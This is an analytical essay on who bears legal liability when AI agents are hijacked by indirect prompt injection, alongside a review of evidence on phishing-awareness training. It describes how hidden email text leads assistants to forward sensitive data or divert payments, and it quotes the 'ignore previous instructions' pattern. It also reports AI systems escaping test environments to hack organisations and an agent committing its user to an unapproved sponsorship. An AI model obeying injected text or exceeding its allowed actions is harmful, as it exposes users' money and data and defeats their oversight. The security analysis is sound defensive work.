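# Who bears responsibility when automation removes the user's decision point

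## The user's decision and the basic rules of liability

Liability rules determine who bears the loss when a criminal deceives a computer user. Much of that law, like much of computer security, developed around a person who chose to open a message, follow a link or approve a payment. AI agents fit this pattern badly. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that reads information and takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money, with little or no step-by-step direction, and it may act on material its user has never seen.

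Suppose an employee opens a fake invoice attached to an email. Malicious software runs, and an outsider copies the firm's confidential correspondence. A colleague loses the same correspondence without opening anything. He has connected an AI assistant to his inbox, and while sorting his mail, the assistant reads a message from a sender he does not know. Text hidden in the message instructs the assistant to collect sensitive emails and forward them to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI companies, contains nearly the same example. Security specialists call the technique indirect prompt injection, and they class the result as a zero-click attack because the victim clicks on nothing.

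The firm suffers the same harm either way, but only the woman who opened the attachment did something an employer or judge could later ask her to justify.

### What a decision point does

A decision point is a moment when a person can accept or refuse an action before it takes effect, such as when deciding whether to open a message or approve a payment.

In security, a decision point is a last check. When a filter misses a fraudulent message, the hope is that a person will notice it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends that users confirm an agent's high-stakes or irreversible actions, which gives them a chance to catch errors caused by faulty reasoning or an attack. It also concedes that some users may approve these requests without thinking.

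Lawyers later examine the same moment for evidence, often of carelessness, and a Scottish case shows how closely a court may look. In October 2015 a fraudster impersonated the managing director of Peebles Media Group, who was leaving for a holiday, and emailed the company's credit controller, Patricia Reilly, to request a series of payments. Over three working days £193,250 left the company's accounts. The bank recovered about £85,000, and the company sued Reilly for the remaining £107,984. SCL's *Employees' Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) identifies the case as the first reported in the UK on an employee's contractual duty of care over phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender.

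In *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, Lord Summers (2019) examined Reilly's decisions one at a time. The emails contained misspellings and the word "swiftly", which the real director said she would not use. He did not think either should have alerted Reilly, who believed her boss was writing from a phone while travelling. Reilly had also clicked through a warning on the bank's website that described almost exactly this fraud. He excused that too, partly because she had seen her line manager do the same the previous Friday and was alone in the office with nobody to consult. She had telephoned the bank's relationship manager, who told her that she lacked authority to make payments but, the judge found, did not tell her to stop.

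Summers did find one breach. Reilly had moved money between company accounts on her own initiative so that the last payments could go through. This did not make her liable, because the loss was not the natural consequence of the breach. He reasoned that if she had asked for approval, she would have emailed the person she took for her boss, and the fraudster would have agreed. The appeal judges refused the company's appeal in 2021, according to Casemine's *Reclaiming Motion Against Employee Negligence in Fraudulent Transactions*.

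The decision points in this case repeatedly failed as a security measure. Two employees clicked through the warning. The bank's own fraud team then flagged the last day's payments as suspicious, but the bank manager released the money once Reilly confirmed that she had made them. These moments still gave the court nearly all the evidence it needed. The claim rested on contract under Scots law, and Summers remarked that employers seldom sue their employees, so it would be unwise to draw broad conclusions from the outcome. The court's questions can be applied more widely, including to the man with the AI assistant. He never read the wording, so he had no chance to notice anything odd in it, and no warning appeared for him to ignore. A court could still examine his earlier choices to use the assistant at all, connect it to the inbox, and let it send mail without asking.

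A decision can also be evidence of consent. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had plainly authorised the agent to approach people, but he had never accepted or refused a sponsorship, so anyone arguing that he consented to one has to stretch his original instruction to cover it.

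The user's decision also matters to causation. When a chatbot drafts an email, Yao observes, the user still decides whether to send it. A court may treat that kind of choice as the real cause of what follows and not hold earlier parties liable, which lawyers call a break in the chain of causation. Similarly, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) predicts that if a user has ChatGPT draft a contract and the contract contains errors, courts will probably hold the user liable and not the developer. When an agent makes a payment or forwards a message without further input, no such choice comes between the software and the harm. Defendants in California also cannot simply point to the software's choice instead, because a state law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

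### The parties, and the missing attacker

The attacker plants the instructions. The developer trains the AI model inside the agent, and the vendor supplies the finished agent product; sometimes one company does both. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, connects it to data and accounts, and sets its permissions. In the example of the two employees, the deployer is their firm. The user is the person the agent acts for. A private person who sets up an agent at home is both user and deployer. There may also be an injured third party, such as a client whose letters were among the forwarded emails.

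These parties control different things. Developers can train models to resist injected instructions. Deployers can confine the agent, restrict what it can access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs. Users grant permissions, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that the possible damage grows with them. The Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility, which it extends to the suppliers of software tools and the operators of websites that agents visit. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but it does not explain how a court should divide a loss, and the Forum's members have an interest in not carrying the whole responsibility themselves.

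The attacker most deserves to pay but can rarely be brought to court. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* compares the more than one million cybercrime complaints and $20.87 billion in reported losses that the FBI counted for 2025 with the 2,590 people whom US federal courts sentenced between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web. The figures cover different years and count different things, so they do not give a conviction rate, but the gap is still enormous. Attackers choose servers and victims with jurisdiction in mind, the United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China, and requests for foreign legal help often move too slowly to save digital evidence. Many victims have also kept no usable records.

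Catching an attacker does not by itself return the victim's money. Most of those convicted have been affiliates and mid-level operators, and even when a court orders repayment, victims can recover only what the defendant still has. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered one member of the Scattered Spider hacking group to repay $13 million. Victims get money back more often when someone stops the transfer in time. The FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, according to TechTarget, and the Peebles company recovered £85,000 through its bank.

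Some recent incidents involved no outside attacker. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a marketplace for AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

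When there is an attacker, the other parties will argue about how far the crime excuses them. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives English lawyers recent, non-binding guidance. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes two of its conclusions in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The first is that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The second is that they are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

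Indirect prompt injection fits both descriptions, because the agent is acting autonomously for a legitimate user and a criminal has turned it to other ends. Whichever description a court starts from, it would probably end up asking what the vendor or deployer could have foreseen and prevented. The starting point still matters, because a court that starts from the agent's autonomy would be more inclined to find against the company than one that starts from the criminal's misuse.

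### The elementary rules

After the first disclosures of rogue agents, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer. It is indeed uncertain how cases will come out, but courts will mostly apply old rules, which a reader can learn from examples that involve no computers.

Most of the basic rules of liability belong to tort law, under which a person whom someone else has wrongfully injured can claim compensation. The most common tort is negligence. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. The claimant must ordinarily prove duty, breach, damage and causation. Motorists owe other road users a duty of reasonable care, and this driver breached it by looking at the phone.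 The death is the damage, a harm that the law recognises. Causation requires that the collision would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically means that the driver could reasonably have anticipated an injury of this kind.

The damage element in negligence can be an obstacle for victims of hijacked agents. Such attacks mostly take money or information, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to entertain negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. A claimant with good proof of carelessness may still have to overcome that reluctance.

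Comparative fault divides a loss among the parties, including the victim, according to their share of the blame. For example, a speeding driver might hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road while reading a message. If the court puts a quarter of the blame on the pedestrian, a $20,000 loss leads to a $15,000 award. Most American states follow some version of this rule, though a few still award nothing to a claimant who was even slightly at fault. In English law, contributory negligence can reduce damages but "is never a complete defence", according to the taskforce, as quoted by Pinsent Masons.

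The taskforce gave the example of a driver who follows a route planned by an AI, knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the driver's damages would likely be reduced. Private users are less likely than commercial ones to have their damages reduced in this way, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. Unlike the driver, someone whose agent read a hidden instruction overnight did not know of the risk, so a defendant who wants to reduce the award will have to show that the person was at fault in how they set up the agent.

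Strict liability applies even when a party took reasonable care. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite and cracks a neighbour's wall may have to pay even if the crew worked carefully. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the doctrine behind such cases as one for unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm despite reasonable care. It is easy to confuse strict liability with negligence when discussing AI. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for not putting a lock on its cage, and thought this a decent way to think about AI models that hack. Blaming the owner for the missing lock is a negligence argument, but common-law courts have traditionally held keepers of wild animals strictly liable, even if the cage had a good lock.

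Product liability is a form of strict liability that applies to commercial sellers. If a rung snaps on a new ladder and the buyer falls, the buyer must show that the ladder was defective when the seller sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the seller was careless. The defect may lie in how that particular ladder was made, in the design of the model, or in missing instructions or warnings. One reason courts have given for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than an injured consumer. Whether an AI agent counts as a product is a separate dispute.

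Liability for an employee works differently again, because one person pays for another's wrong. If a delivery driver on her rounds carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim against the driver's employer, even if the employer was not careless. If the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip, the employer ordinarily would not be liable. Similar questions arise with an agent in the legal sense, a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats agency law as a guide to the limits of an agent's discretion when instructions don't cover a situation, and to who is liable when the principal, the agent or an outsider suffers harm.

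Lawyers disagree about whether these rules can extend to software agents. *Insuring emerging risks* describes extending employer liability to AI agents as plausible. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK taskforce rejected the idea for English law because one party can be liable for another's wrong only if the other is a legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. A firm could still be liable for an employee's negligent use of an AI. It could also be liable, without being negligent itself, where it owed a duty it could not delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely.

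### Liability and blame

Legal liability and moral responsibility often differ. The contractor with the dynamite may owe money despite having done nothing wrong. In the Peebles case, Summers blamed the fraudster, "the real culprit", whom nobody had caught. Reilly won in court, but by then the company had dismissed her and demoted her line manager. In the BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam*, she described being unable to earn a living for four years and fearing that she would lose her house. The company bore the loss of the £107,984 that was not recovered.

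Some writers fear that with AI nobody will be responsible in either sense, a problem Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes the gap as arising when a system learns or adapts beyond what its maker could foresee, so that the maker is hard to hold responsible and the user is not responsible either, having had no control. The worry seems weaker for injected instructions than for a machine that goes wrong in some novel way. AI companies publish warnings about prompt injection, so a vendor can hardly call this kind of attack unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted the particular message. Yao accepts that foreseeability at this general level helps to establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not determine how a court should split the fault among several parties.

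A legislature can make someone pay for a loss without finding anyone to blame. The questions that follow are mainly about liability in the sense of who pays. If no rule shifts the loss, it stays with the person who suffered it.

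## How an agent comes to act on content nobody opened

The following case is invented, but researchers and companies have tested attacks much like the one it describes. An individual and a ten-person accounting firm subscribe to the same email assistant, which its vendor built on another company's AI model. Overnight, the assistant reads new mail, answers routine messages and pays bills by transfer from a linked bank account. At the firm, it can also open clients' tax records.

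One night the same message reaches both inboxes. Nobody opens it, but the assistant reads it. Because of text in the message that a person would not see on the screen, the assistant pays $18,000 from each account to a stranger and sends 400 of the firm's client tax records to an outside address. It asks nobody to confirm, and in its morning summary it reports only that it has dealt with the mail and paid a bill.

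The private person is both user and deployer here. The firm deploys its own copy, and its clients, whose records a criminal now has, may never have heard of the assistant.

### From the inbox to the bank

The attacker first has to put text where the agent will find it, which takes no special access because anyone can send an email. The email provider might block the message as spam. If it doesn't, the user sees at most one more unread email, and opening it might not reveal the instructions, because the attacker can hide the text from human readers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also lists calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and ordinary web pages as places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions.

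The agent then reads the message while doing work for the user. The vendor has designed how it searches for material, and the deployer has chosen which mailboxes and folders to connect. Users also have some influence, and OpenAI advises them to give specific tasks and avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. The advice is sensible, but anyone who uses an email assistant has to let it read email from strangers. The user sees their own request on the screen and perhaps a notice that the assistant is searching the mailbox.

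The failure happens inside the model. The software joins the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved message into one stretch of text, and the model continues that text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Nothing reliably marks some words as commands and others as material to work on. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the CV, and the model may comply.

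David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article in December 2025 because he had noticed experienced colleagues mistaking prompt injection for an older problem, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, and vendors can label outside text or scan it for suspicious instructions. These measures, which the user doesn't see, only make the model less likely to obey instructions in outside text.

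Next, the agent acts with the user's access. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and tells designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model may be able to use every tool connected to it. He therefore favours fixed rules outside the model. Under one such rule, an agent processing a stranger's email has only the privileges the stranger would have. The invented assistant could then summarise the message but could not open the tax folder. It also could not pay a genuine invoice from a new supplier. Customers bought the assistant partly for that purpose, so the vendor has a commercial reason not to adopt the rule.

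Payments are also hard to protect because an attacker doesn't have to divert the agent to a new task. If the user already wants a bill paid, the attacker only has to supply a false amount or recipient. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases of this kind in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute cites a claim of $1,074.99, but the platform's record authorises only $899.99. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models, none of them among the newest. Restricting which tools the agent could call, and how, reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent was using the right tool with the wrong values.

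Finally, the data or money leaves. The deployer could have restricted which addresses the assistant can send files to, and the bank could have queried the payment. A phone call from the bank might work better here than in the Peebles case, where the bank reached the employee whom the fraudster had deceived. The owner of the accounting firm has not been deceived, so she would presumably say that she knew of no such payment.

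Without a call like that, she may have no reason to look. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing message causes the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most agents log their actions, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

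### EchoLeak

In 2025, security researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and documents, could fail in this way. Through a flaw known as EchoLeak, an outsider with no account at the organisation could obtain internal data by sending a single email, without any employee opening, clicking or approving anything. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

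Several protections failed in succession. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Inside the model, a stranger's text then gained influence over material that only the employee was entitled to use. The application's controls on links and outside connections, which should have kept the data in, also failed. Microsoft had built all of these protections, and an employee had no way to inspect or strengthen them.

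Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, and no attacker is known to have used it. EchoLeak shows that a zero-click attack on a commercial assistant was possible, but it caused no known loss that anyone could litigate, and it doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

### How far the user is from the attack

Victims of a zero-click attack have usually done something, but nothing malicious or careless-looking. Ordinary phishing relies on the person clicking the attacker's link or opening the attachment, whereas an innocent request to an agent may be enough. OpenAI demonstrated this with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, using an automated attacker it had trained to find weaknesses. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's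 name, and never wrote the reply.

The assistant in the invented case can act without a request, and such products now exist. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the model behind them, says that dots are more likely to encounter new emails and other outside content because they work proactively. When an agent like this goes wrong, the user may have made their last relevant decision months earlier, when they chose a setting.

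The attacker may also have acted long before any harm occurs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent reads during a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Nothing looks wrong during either the search or the later task. An investigator would then struggle to identify which message or page caused the loss, let alone who should have stopped it.

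Some background agents leave the final choice to the user, but an outsider may already have influenced the advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a product's provider plant instructions only in the text about its own product. The provider knew nothing about the user, but the agent used what it knew about the user to argue for the product. Acceptance of the product rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. Other AI models played the users, so these figures can't be applied to people. The results still suggest that a user can have a decision point but lack honest information on which to decide.

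### How common injected content is, and how often agents obey it

The best count of injected instructions on the live web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories about injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Searching two other services for such text brought the total to about 15,400.

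Website operators had placed about four fifths of the injections in the main crawl themselves, often to disrupt or detect AI programs that collect their content. The most common template was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Other injections promoted a product or reputation. Most were not attempts at theft. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. The count is best read as a minimum because a phrase search misses attacks in unfamiliar wording. It also doesn't cover private inboxes, where the invented attack takes place.

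Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models did so most often. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. How a vendor feeds a page to the model therefore makes a large difference, and users never see this design choice.

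Those were mostly crude injections. For skilled attackers, the main evidence is the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate, so persistence helped. But contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know as much, and the researchers describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of real-world frequency.

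Newer models do much better. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, made a benchmark from the strongest attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic report how often an attacker succeeds on it at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI reports a rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and says that most other companies' models fell between 24% and 53%.

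OpenAI's test of dots comes closest to the invented case. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks that tried to obtain private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded, and neither did any of 2,638 attempts in which an automated attacker revised its email after each failure. This is strong evidence that a well-defended agent can resist many hostile emails, but the test did not cover other vendors' products. OpenAI also says that it is still addressing known vulnerabilities in dots, and that exploiting them typically takes considerable effort and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

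Even a very low success rate can be worthwhile for a criminal, because emails cost almost nothing. If each message has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a *p* of 0.1%, the single-attempt figure for Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark, a thousand messages would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because copies of one assistant share the same weaknesses. A given email will probably either fail nearly everywhere or work on many customers at once. Anthropic makes a similar point about a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. In the invented case, one message emptied two unrelated accounts this way.

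### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

In December 2025 the NCSC's David C wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and warned buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. Later that month OpenAI said that the problem, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. In March 2026 OpenAI added that filtering an agent's inputs is not enough, and that designers must also limit the damage from manipulation that succeeds.

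Later results look more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming text and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic later reported that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Auto Mode in 110 browser scenarios.

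A result of zero depends on the attacker. Anthropic published results for software development tasks against two automated attackers from Gray Swan, which had trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no scanning of inputs | Stronger attacker, no scanning | Stronger attacker, with scanning |
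|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safe against the earlier attacker but almost defenceless against the stronger one. Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, and real criminals rarely get 200 attempts at a target without someone noticing. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which the system passed requests that a separate safety filter had flagged as cybersecurity risks. So a customer's exposure can depend on a model substitution inside the vendor's system that the customer can't control.

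These results are compatible with what the NCSC and OpenAI said in 2025. Vendors have made attacks rare in many settings and stopped all of them in some tests. But they did this by layering defences around a model that still cannot be relied on to separate instructions from data, and none of them offers a guarantee like the one programmers have against SQL injection. Whether a product with a permanent weakness is legally defective is a separate question. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model.

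The Decoder objected that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to recognise a scam, whereas only the company can find a technical fix for prompt injection. The objection is largely right, although OpenAI does recommend some precautions to users, such as keeping the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and checking confirmation requests carefully. Logging out limits what an attacker can reach, but it does not help the user recognise a malicious message that only the agent has read.

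## What security training achieves

Long before AI agents existed, employers tried to stop email fraud by training their employees. That training can affect liability, because an employee who opens a fake invoice after taking a phishing course looks more careless than one who was never warned. How much blame the trained employee deserves depends partly on whether such courses help people resist fraud.

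Most organisations train staff in security through annual awareness courses, embedded training, or both. In an annual course, employees watch videos and take quizzes about security threats. In embedded training, the organisation sends staff fake phishing emails without notice, and anyone who clicks the link is taken to a lesson.

Much of the demand for security awareness training comes from rules, several of which Rozema and Davis (2025) list in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. The American health privacy law HIPAA requires such training, and the EU's data protection regulation and the payment card industry's security standard encourage or require it. The US health department also recommends monthly phishing simulations for all but small healthcare organisations, and many employers train staff partly to satisfy their insurers. The demand is understandable, since the recipient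 is the last check when a filter fails and auditors can easily count completed courses. They would need an experiment to find out whether the training had made staff harder to fool.

### A randomised experiment in a hospital system

UC San Diego Health ran such an experiment in 2023. It randomly divided its employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. Employees in four of the groups saw a lesson if they clicked: a static page of general tips, an interactive exercise with questions, or a version of either tailored to the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error page. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed how 19,789 employees responded.

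On average, employees in the four trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group. The difference is statistically significant, but the lure (the email's pretext) mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. The table gives click rates for five of the ten lures, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

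| Lure | Untrained group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Employees who resisted one phishing email often clicked on a later one. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

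Every employee had to take the annual course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. Instead, they compared people by how recently they had finished it. Those who had completed the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. This comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone had kept from earlier years, but previous research suggests that what people learn in such courses fades within months.

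The embedded lessons may have done so little because few staff studied them. Depending on the format, staff closed between 37% and 51% of the lessons immediately. More than three quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute, and staff completed only 24% of them.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than people who received one and left it unfinished. This is the experiment's most encouraging result, but people were not randomly assigned to finish, and those who complete an exercise they could close may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness were the whole explanation, people who completed the static lessons should also have done better, and they did not. This argument has some merit, but employees could complete a static lesson by scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas the interactive lesson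 required an answer to every question, so finishing it was a stricter test of diligence.

The experiment covered a single employer and counted clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password. It also didn't measure whether training led staff to report more suspicious emails.

### Lessons that made things worse

Embedded training did worse in an earlier field experiment. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes a 15-month study at a large logistics, finance and transport company, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw an optional training page after falling for one. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password on a fake site, compared with 2,155 in the half that received no training.

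Lain and colleagues suspect that a false sense of security explains the difference in behaviour. 151 employees completed a questionnaire, and of those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is weak evidence for the explanation, although the difference itself comes from a large randomised comparison.

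The same experiment tested warnings placed on top of suspicious emails, and these worked much better. Employees who saw a short warning took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in an equally large group that saw none. But the company put the warnings only on its simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on legitimate messages, and people might begin to ignore them.

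Compulsory lessons don't seem to solve the problem. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues found that embedded training could slightly reduce later failures. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who received it did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that mandatory training gave the most susceptible participants no additional benefit, and that regular reminders mattered more than the content of the lessons. It also describes a 2019 study at an American healthcare organisation, where employees who had clicked on at least five lures were required to take a course but remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

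Rozema and Davis tried to reproduce the poor results at an American financial technology firm with 12,511 employees. One group watched lectures, another watched lectures and did interactive exercises, and a third received no training before the test. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in San Diego, the lure mattered more than the training. Click rates rose from 7% for emails that were easy to recognize as phishing to 15% for those that were hard to recognize.

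The title of their paper claims more than the data support. The untrained group had only 462 employees because the firm had to train nearly everyone for compliance reasons. The margin of error on the comparison is therefore almost three percentage points either way, so the study rules out a large average benefit but could easily have missed a small one of the size found in San Diego. Training also showed some sign of helping with the hardest emails.

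In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking once and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next lure by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. The increase nearly disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion and explained how to report a suspicious email, which suggests that lesson design matters. By their lower estimate, most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people or their jobs, not the effect of the previous click. They conclude that repeat clickers may need technical protection or a redesigned workflow more than another lesson.

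### The case for training

The research as a whole is more favourable than these field studies. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a substantial average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The benefit was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour, but 0.36 for behaviour itself. The confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or none. People evidently learn from training, but it is harder to get them to apply it when they are busy and not thinking about security. Many of the favourable studies also took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on material that a hospital employee closes in seconds.

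Companies that measure their own programmes often report large improvements. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies for a year. Anyone who failed a phishing simulation had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained group for comparison. One email template fooled 36% of recipients and others fooled nobody, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced part of the fall.

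Among the employees Tóth and colleagues studied, about 70% of those who failed and took the course didn't fail again. The paper describes them as 70% less likely to fail again, but most of them might not have failed again even without the course. In the experiment by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, about 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, although half of the participants received no lesson.

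Vendors' benchmarks have the same weakness, and vendors also have a commercial interest in the results. KnowBe4, which sells training, reports a 4.1% failure rate at companies with continuing programmes. A customer can reach a figure like that by choosing easy lures. The median click rate in email simulations is now 1.4%, according to the Verizon data in Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, but nine of the ten San Diego lures had higher click rates even among trained staff. Proofpoint, whose platform and lessons the San Diego hospital system used, has acknowledged that the large controlled evaluations found "almost zero efficacy" for annual training and phishing programmes.

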